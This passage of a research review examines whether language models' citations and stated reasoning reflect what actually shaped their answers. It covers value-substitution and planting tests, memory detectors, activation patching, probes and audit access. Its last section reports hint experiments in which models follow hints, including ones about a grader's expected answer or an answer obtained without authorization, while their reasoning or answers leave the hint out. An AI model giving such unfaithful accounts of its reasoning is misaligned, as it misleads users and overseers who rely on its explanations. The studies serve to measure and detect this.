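None of the agents was reliably better than the original. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, so it probably rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

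The likely explanation is that training rewarded the agents for their answers (and, for R-Search, its search steps) but did not penalize them for citing the wrong passage. The test also differed from training because the agents could not run their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

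Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the training reward and penalizing a model when its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, since it needs no judge model. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained on such cases might learn only to discount the ends of passages.

### Replacing a value

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the origin of the answer instead of the choice of citation. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

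1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. Skip the case if the value is also in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages and their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count the claim as coming from memory. Discard answers that contain neither.

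In one case, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B when the Seljuk Empire began and ended, and changed the date in the passages to 1866. The model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages. In another, they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote "June 29, 1967", which is wrong but faithful to its source.

They tested six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions, with five Wikipedia passages each:

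| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more often, although the mid-sized ones were too close to rank. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost double that of the Qwen model of about the same size.

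The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims from memory, much as they did to claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't rely on missing citations to identify claims from memory.

The method covers only claims with a number that also appears in the passages. About 70% of ASQA answers contained such a claim, but far fewer did in two other datasets. Qwen2.5-7B's rates of 4.5% and 2.4% in those datasets correspond to only four and three cases. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19% to 24% of the edited records because the new answer gave neither the original nor the edited value, and they cannot tell whether these records differed from the ones they kept.

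### How far to move the value

The measured rate depends on how implausible the false value is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a passage placing the iPhone in the nineteenth century is showing good judgement, which does not mean it would have ignored an accurate passage. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the closest approximation to an ordinary run, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates for these two models than the headline figures.

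Earlier work had found the same pattern in larger models. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered drug doses, dates, names and other facts by varying amounts, and the models adopted the altered fact less often as it moved further from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams without a document, although the reference answer was 30. It answered 45 when an altered document gave that dose, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300.

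The models in that study also stuck to their answers from memory much more often than those that Abbas and colleagues tested. When only the original answer was correct, Claude Opus kept it 59% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. These percentages exclude questions that the models could not answer from memory, and many of the alterations were extreme, so the results do not show that larger models post-rationalize more. But they are a reason not to treat 15.7% as an upper limit.

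The wording of the false evidence also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models answered from memory 47% of the time in a study that swapped names in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time in another that used fluent counter-evidence. Replacing a number leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so other details may still point to the original date.

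The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.4% with no example answers to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no significant difference.

### Dates left in titles

The first version of the substitution test had a serious error. Abbas and colleagues replaced values in the body of each passage but not in its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have taken the year from the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

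People who labelled the answers without seeing the automatic labels exposed the problem. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of the disagreements had this cause. In 31% to 95% of the cases originally counted as memory, depending on the condition, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. The correction lowered every rate that the researchers had measured:

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
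|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The error had roughly doubled the rates on ASQA for two models and multiplied the rate on QAMPARI almost sevenfold. The old rates were also fairly similar across datasets, and the researchers had at first taken this similarity for a stable finding. Any test that replaces facts has the same weakness. In the lighthouse run, an editor would also have to change 1931 in the web addresses and reword phrases such as "two years after the 1929 crash".

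### The model that noticed

Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but flagged it as a possible error in 140 cases, a quarter of its records. This happened five times with Llama, once with Qwen2.5-7B and never with the smaller models. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and could be an error. Other such answers also included the date from the model's memory.

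About four fifths of the 14B model's objections concerned ordinary years, so it was not merely rejecting dates in the future. Forty-three of its objections concerned dates that had moved by only two to five years. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) similarly reports that larger models are better at judging whether the facts they receive are true.

These answers are hard to classify. The researchers counted them as coming from the passages because the model repeated the passages' value. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a later check of 120 answers from this model, the majority view of three annotators matched the automatic label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was "passages" but the annotators attributed the answer to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while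 objecting to it.

This is the best response for a reader in any of these experiments, because it gives what the source says along with a warning that the source may be wrong. But it may also make substitution tests harder to interpret as models improve, because a model that detects signs of an edit may not use the passages as it normally would.

### Why the rates differ

The three studies measure related but different failures:

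| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Add a phrase to another document | Add four words to another passage | Replace a value in every passage |
| Failure | The model cites the altered document | The model cites the altered passage | The model repeats the original value |
| Cases counted | Those where the phrase reappeared | All testable cited sentences | Those where the answer gave the old or new value |
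| Models | Command R+ (104B) | Qwen2.5-7B and three agents | Six models from 0.5B to 14B |
| Rates | 12–57% | 3–15% for the original model | 1.2–15.7% |

A model could fail either kind of test and pass the other. If the lighthouse model takes 1931 from Passage A but picks its citations by matching words, it would fail the planting test and pass the substitution test. If it answers 1931 from memory but always cites the passage with the best evidence, it would pass the planting test and fail the substitution test. The failures can occur separately because answering and citing may rely on different processes, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests based on measurements inside one model.

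The difference between the two planting studies is harder to explain, since they also used different models. Counting only cases where the phrase reappeared raised the earlier rates, but the rate for relevant, uncited documents was still 39% when all cases were counted. The one-citation rule probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, because Khan and Bhuyan's model could fail only by dropping its original source, while Command R+ could fail just by adding another.

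Abbas and colleagues say the title error is the main reason their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. The error explains why the early figures from Abbas and colleagues were too high, but it cannot explain the planting results, because a planting test does not try to remove the original fact. Their better explanations are that the tests measure different things and that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the failure.

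### Ten ways to detect an answer from memory

A substitution test requires a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They scored the same claims with ten methods and compared the results with the labels from the substitution test. The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | What it compares | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
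|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level divergence | Predictions for the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| Token-level change in entropy | The model's uncertainty about the value, with and without the passages | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| ConSens | How predictable the text is, with and without the passages | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Sufficiency | The effect of keeping only some passages | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
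| Sentence-level likelihood | The sentence's probability, with and without the passages | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Leave-one-out, summed | The effect of removing each passage | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| Leave-one-out, largest | The largest effect of removing one passage | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Necessity | The effect of removing the supporting text | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Entailment check | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
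| TrustMargin | The likelihood margin between memory and passages | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

The two best methods look at the point where the model is about to write the disputed value. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is there:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over everything the model could write next and *p* is the probability of each option. The score is the change in *H* when the passages are taken away.

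In a simplified lighthouse case, suppose the model learned the date in training and, without any passages, gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33. The passages raise the probability of 1931 to 0.99 and lower the entropy to 0.06, a change of 0.27. A model that had not learned the date might give ten years equal probability, for an entropy of 2.30. If the passages bring it to the same 0.06, the change is 2.24. A small change suggests that the model had already learned the date.

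Once the passages are in the prompt, both models look almost equally certain. On five of the six models, measurements taken only with the passages present did no better than chance, so the useful information comes from what the model would have predicted without the passages.

Scores for a whole sentence work less well because a dozen ordinary words dilute the one that matters. Methods that remove passages are weak for the same reasons they miss familiar or redundant evidence. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim, and its AUROC was 0.507. None of these methods was designed to distinguish what a model remembers from what it reads, and most entries in the table are the researchers' own versions of the published methods.

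The figure of 0.79 somewhat overstates the method's performance. It includes the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory, and without that model both token-level means fall to about 0.77. The method was also given the value to examine. When it had to pick the most suspicious of all the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC dropped from 0.760 to 0.668.

### Are entailment checks structurally blind?

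Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment classifiers on the six models. The 24 AUROC values averaged 0.532, barely above chance. They conclude that checking whether a cited passage supports a claim is "structurally blind" to answers from memory, because the model then picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. Such an answer would pass even a perfect check.

That argument is sound for ordinary citations, but in this experiment the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so a claim from memory contradicted the text the checker was given. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages.

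The mismatches should have been easy to detect, because searching the cited passage for the number would have flagged all 35 claims from memory and only 3.5% of the others, an AUROC of about 0.98. The classifier's AUROC on the cited passages was 0.532, and it gave the contradicted claims a higher average support score than the supported ones (0.329 against 0.214). This is strong evidence that the classifier failed to detect the changed number, but it is not evidence that support checks must fail.

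This weakness has been known since at least 2019. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik et al., 2019) tested nine entailment models on reasoning about quantities and found that, on average, they did no better than always choosing the most common label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) describes a shortcut in which a model relies on the words a claim and a passage share and ignores their order. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found high entailment scores for meaningless sentences whose wording overlapped with the text. A model that relies on such overlap could miss a substituted date, because the claim and the passage may still share every other word.

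The classifier may also have preferred claims that sound true. In this test, the claims from memory kept the original date, while those that followed the passages contained false dates, such as 1967 for the iPhone. Abbas and colleagues did not examine this, but it would explain why the claims from memory, which the passages contradicted, scored higher.

A larger language model might do better, but this isn't guaranteed. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, cite an earlier test in which LLM judges missed the effect of planted errors in more than half of cases on average. In their own experiments, they altered more and more dates, names and other details in correct answers. A method that split each answer into claims and checked them separately tracked the increase in errors better than a model that judged the whole answer. The experiments compared answers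 with a reference answer rather than a cited passage, but checking one fact at a time should also help to catch a changed year.

Abbas and colleagues' result is still a useful warning about entailment classifiers. A support check that cannot distinguish 1931 from 1907 will miss ordinary citation errors as well as post-rationalization. To test the structural claim, researchers would need to run the unedited passages through a checker that handles numbers well.

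### Knowing an answer and using it

The best detectors measure what the model knew before it read anything, and a model can know an answer without relying on that knowledge. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether it could produce the value with no passages:

| Without passages, the model | Claims | Kept to memory after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|
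| Could produce the value | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 (86.8%) |
| Could not produce the value | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 (97.1%) |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it already knew the fact, which is why the detectors work at all. But a detector that flagged every known fact would be wrong 191 times out of 220. The token-level method's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651 when the test was limited to facts the model already knew.

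The six claims in the bottom row are odd because the model repeated a value that it could not produce without help. The passages may have cued the answer, even though they contained the wrong date.

*MemoReason* (2026) measures the effect of a model's prior knowledge more cleanly by pairing documents about real people and places with fictitious versions built from the same templates. The structure of the text and the question stay the same, so a difference in performance between the two versions can be attributed to the model's familiarity with the subject. This gives an average effect for a set of questions but does not identify which answers came from memory.

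The same difficulty affects the labels from the substitution test. The edited run shows only whether the model follows its memory or the passages when they disagree, not which of them it used when they agreed. A model that took the date from Passage A might fall back on memory when the passage is edited to say 1907, while one that originally answered from memory might switch to the new date when three passages contradict it. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of original answers that came from memory.

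A large difference between answers with and without passages also does not show which answer is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested AdaCAD, a method that gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. AdaCAD had the second-highest score when the documents were correct. On altered documents, it scored 12 points below a model that read them normally, because it also gave the false information more influence.

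### When flagging is worth it

A system with a detector could warn readers about claims that probably came from memory. Each correct warning has a benefit, and each false one wastes a reader's time on a sound citation. Let *c* be the cost of missing a claim from memory, measured in false warnings. If a share *p* of the warnings are correct (the precision), the average gain per warning is

*pc* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − 1

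Warnings are therefore worthwhile only if

*p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues achieved was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. Out of 100 warnings, 45 would be right and 55 wrong:

| Cost of a missed claim (*c*) | Precision needed | Net gain from 100 warnings at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | +35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +80 |
| 5 | 0.17 | +170 |

If a missed claim and a false warning are equally harmful, warnings do more harm than good, which is why the researchers conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. But equal harm is a strong assumption. At a precision of 0.45, warnings become worthwhile once a missed claim is more than 1.22 times as harmful as a false warning. This ratio, *c*, could be much higher in law or medicine, where a false warning wastes a minute and a misleading citation may lead to a bad decision.

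The detector was less useful for the other models. With a missed claim weighted three times as heavily as a false warning, it reduced total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. A high base rate also raised precision for the 14B model, since about one in five claims in the scoring set came from memory. A working product would also have to find the suspicious value itself, so its precision would probably be lower still.

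## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can test how a model's output depends on its input by removing or altering passages. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also look for the components that produce a citation and check whether the same components produce the answer.

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers that they update through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and is thought to help recall facts from training. The numbers computed inside the model are called activations. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

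### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which components matter for a particular behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one component's output with the saved value.
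3. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other components.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching won't identify components that handle only what the prompts have in common.

To study citations in the lighthouse case, a researcher could give the model Passage A in a "clean" run and an irrelevant passage in a "corrupted" run. After the date, the model can either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Let *D* be the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. The normalized score of a patch into the corrupted run is

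score = (*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted)

Suppose *D* is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and copying one head's output into the corrupted run raises it to −0.8. The score is 1.2/6, or 0.2, so this head restores a fifth of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that scores can fall outside this range.

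Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. As with passages, a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. For example, if a citation needs two components to work together, damaging either one prevents it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe "backup heads" that partly take over when another head fails, which can hide that head's importance, much as Passage B hides the importance of Passage A in a removal test.

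### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used patching to study citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor that had the same structure and matching lengths but different facts. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. For the patching analysis, they kept examples that shared one sentence template and in which the more likely output was clearly a citation in one run and a full stop in the other.

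The citation decision depended on many heads and MLPs throughout the model rather than on a single "citation head". Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This is the pattern to expect if several conditions must hold at once.

One of these conditions seems to be a matching name. An early MLP processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes the result to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks the name as one that already appeared in the document. Components in layers 10 to 20 then add to this signal, and later layers turn it into a preference for the bracket or the full stop.

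This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The distractors changed the subject and the answer together, and the activation at the second "Uganda" could carry information about the whole document, including the capital. A distractor such as "Uganda exports coffee", which keeps the subject but omits the answer, would separate the two. If matching names are enough, the lighthouse model might cite Passage C just because it mentions Carrow Head. The planting experiments also suggest that superficial matches can lead models to cite a passage.

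If a model cites a document because the answer came from it, the activations at the answer ("Kampala") should be important. Van Dort and Heuss report that these were not among the most decisive, and suggest that a separate process may generate the citation in parallel with the answer. But they also report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, so their evidence is mixed. Some effect there is unavoidable, since the model predicts the bracket or full stop from the last token before it. The cluster therefore doesn't show that the model based its citation on the answer, but it makes the answer's role harder to rule out.

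### Turning citations up and down

The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the components they had identified by a constant. They also tried this, without further tuning, on HotpotQA, where a strictly correct citation includes all the required documents and no others.

| Test | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations on PopQA | 1.2 | Over 90% restored |
| Spurious citations on PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed |
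| Strictly correct citations on 6,808 HotpotQA questions | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Correct answer and strictly correct citations on HotpotQA | 1.3 | Rose from 4 questions to 124 |

Restoring missing citations had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, and suppressing spurious ones reduced correctness slightly. This is the best evidence that citing can be partly independent of answering. But there were only 13 spurious citations, so the 95% confidence interval for the share suppressed is wide, from about 42% to 87%.

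Across the whole PopQA set, amplifying the components produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more spurious ones when it was not. The components seem to control how readily the model cites in general. Adjusting them gives more control over citations but does not ensure that the model used the documents it cites.

The HotpotQA result is a large relative improvement, but more than 97% of the answers still failed the strict test. Some failed only because of their format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. The task also requires choosing among documents, which the single-document experiments did not.

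None of this shows that a particular citation was unfaithful. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so nobody knows how much they overlap with those that produce the citation. The study covers one small model, and its map of components comes from one template. It also identifies components but not the pathways between them. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component, could test those pathways.

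The choice of measure may matter too. In an experiment on factual recall, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Van Dort and Heuss used only a logit difference, which cannot always distinguish a component that promotes citations from one that discourages ending the sentence.

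### MIRAGE and ARC-JSD

Other methods use a model's internal workings to link parts of an answer to parts of the retrieved text. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present MIRAGE, which works in two steps:

1. Compare the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without the documents, and select the tokens whose predictions change most.
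2. For each selected token, find the words in the documents that favoured it over the token the model would otherwise have written. Then cite the documents containing those words.

The second step uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input token would affect the prediction. If the lighthouse model would have written 1925 without any passages, MIRAGE looks for the words that made 1931 more likely than 1925, which are probably in Passages A and B. The first step may skip the date if the model could have produced it without the passages, even if the model did take the date from one of them.

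Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 test examples in five languages. It matched 83.4% of the labels, or 86.7% after they tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter entailment checker matched 84.2% when given English machine translations. But the labels record whether a document supports the answer, not whether the document influenced the model.

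On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the citations that Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote itself. With a Llama 2 model of the same size, MIRAGE's citations scored 27.6 and the model's own scored 26.0. An entailment model judged the citations, so this test also measures whether the cited sources support the answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, present ARC-JSD. Like leave-one-out scoring, it removes one sentence at a time while keeping the original answer fixed. It compares all the model's next-token probabilities at each position, not only the probability of the answer. It measures the change at each position with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical predictions to 1 bit for completely different ones, and adds up the results. On question-answering datasets, ARC-JSD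 was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods at finding the sentence marked as evidence. These labels, too, show which sentence contains the evidence, not whether it influenced the model's answer.

The method then applies the same comparison to individual heads and MLPs, with and without the top-ranked sentence. Intervening on these components gives more direct evidence that they matter. When Li and colleagues weakened the five highest-ranked heads and MLPs in cases where these components seemed to push against the answer, the share of answers that contradicted the available evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random components reduced it only to 12.7% and made the answers less accurate. In another test, disabling the ten top-ranked heads changed the output by 2.23 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.53 ± 0.76 for random heads. This is weaker evidence, because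 the random results varied widely and the researchers had chosen the heads using the same measure.

Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the system should report that it used no evidence. In the lighthouse case, removing Passage A or Passage B alone lowers the probability of 1931 from 0.95 to 0.94, a divergence of only about 0.0003 bits if all other dates count as one option. The system could therefore report that it used no evidence for the date, even though removing both passages would lower the probability to 0.10.

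Attention weights, which set how much each head draws on each earlier token, take less computation to use. Averaging them across heads is unreliable because some heads are much more informative than others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore learn a weight for each head by removing random parts of the text in training examples. After training, the method needs no removals for a new answer, and they report that it performs about as well as methods that make many. Because it learns from the effects of removal, it probably also has trouble with redundant passages.

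### Reading or remembering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To train one to detect whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's training, they need examples where the source is known. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created such examples from Wikipedia. If a model could already produce a name without the passage, they removed the name from the passage, so the answer had to come from training. If it could not, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the passage.

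On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96. But the correct answer, a name, appeared in the prompt only when the model had to read it there, so a probe could rely partly on whether the name was present. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer in an unrelated passage, a simple linear probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, which is close to guessing.

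In ordinary use, the passage given to a model may state a fact the model already learned in training. The linear probe attributed 87.1% of answers in such cases to the passage, but there was no independent way to check this. Each model also needs its own probe, which may need retraining when the model changes.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a passage to detect whether the passage was in its training data. Across nine models, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the passage's likelihood. They state that detecting this does not establish which source the model used for a particular answer. Detectors based on output probabilities have the same limitation, because a model can know a fact without using it.

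A strong contribution from memory does not mean that a citation is wrong. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found in *FACTUM* that the MLPs of two Llama models, which they treat as the source of remembered facts, were more active when the cited document supported the claim. This may be because the model is more likely to cite correctly when its memory agrees with the document. Their detector for unsupported citations reached an AUROC of 0.737 on the larger model, compared with about 0.67 for simple measures of uncertainty. However, about two thirds of its warnings were false.

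### The access these methods need

| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Ability to read and overwrite activations during a run |
| MIRAGE | Next-token probabilities and gradients |
| ARC-JSD, ranking sentences | All next-token probabilities for a fixed answer |
| ARC-JSD, ranking components | The outputs of individual heads and MLPs |
| Learned attention weights | Attention weights, plus answer probabilities for training |
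| Probes | Activations |

Open models give auditors access to weights, activations and gradients. For closed models, auditors often have only black-box access, so they can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that access to the model's internals would allow much closer scrutiny. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion.

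*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a company that builds its product on someone else's model may hold the prompts, logs and retrieved documents, but not the model's weights. The company could therefore remove or alter passages and rerun the *write* step, but it could not patch activations. An outside regulator who sees only the finished answer can do less, and may not even know which passages the model received.

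Running an open model on a closed model's answer would not reliably show how the closed model produced it, because the two models may produce the same sentence in different ways. Qi and colleagues excluded a set of human-labelled answers from Google's PaLM for this reason. An auditor could instead ask the developer to run the tests, but would then need a way to confirm that the developer tested the model that customers use.

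## Experiments on stated reasoning

Research products often show users an account of the model's reasoning, such as "Two sources agree on 1931, and the county history is the more authoritative." Researchers can test such a statement by changing the input, without access to the model's activations. If the statement is true, certain changes should alter the answer.

Most of these experiments concern chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, usually separate from the visible answer. Some products show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

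### The hint experiment

The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches in 100 cases and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40, its rate is 40%. Cases where the model ignored the hint do not count, because there was no influence to report.

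A retrieved passage can serve as the hint. Suppose the lighthouse model answers 1931 from Passages A, B and C. A researcher adds an anonymous forum post that gives 1925, changing nothing else, and the answer becomes 1925. The model's reasoning reports the post's influence if it mentions the post, but omits it if it argues only that "1931" in the county history must be a misprint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning, for example by cutting it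 short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's 2025 study gave models six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and two automated judges then read the reasoning:

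| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
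| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in Anthropic's study, but this does not show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed, and the hosted model may have changed.

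### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Two methods of classifying the same reasoning text gave different results in more than a quarter of cases. The keyword method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. Only cases without a match went to a panel of three language models. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case on whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

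*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) describes a typical disagreement between two ways of judging whether a model acknowledges a hint. The model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and concludes, "I also arrive at B." The keyword method counts this as acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not. In 883 cases with the professor hint, only the keyword method found an acknowledgement. The reverse happened in just two.

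The stricter reading seems better here. The model had given a different answer without the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, and mentioning the professor does not correct it. But Claude Sonnet 4 could also be too lenient, as when it counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to the answer hidden in the question's data.

Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so neither overall rate has a human benchmark. The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models, as Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the keyword method and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A third figure, 74.4% for the keyword method without the panel, is doubtful because Young's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%.

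### Thinking text and visible answers

The judges in these comparisons read the reasoning, which a user may never see, so Young also ran a simple keyword count on the thinking text and the visible answer separately. On average, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of answers.

A companion study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sorted 10,506 cases by where the words appeared:

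| Location of hint-related words | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

Much of this gap arises because the prompt asked for one option, and many visible answers were a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers, but most of those answers included no explanation, so they were uninformative but did not give a false account of its reasoning.

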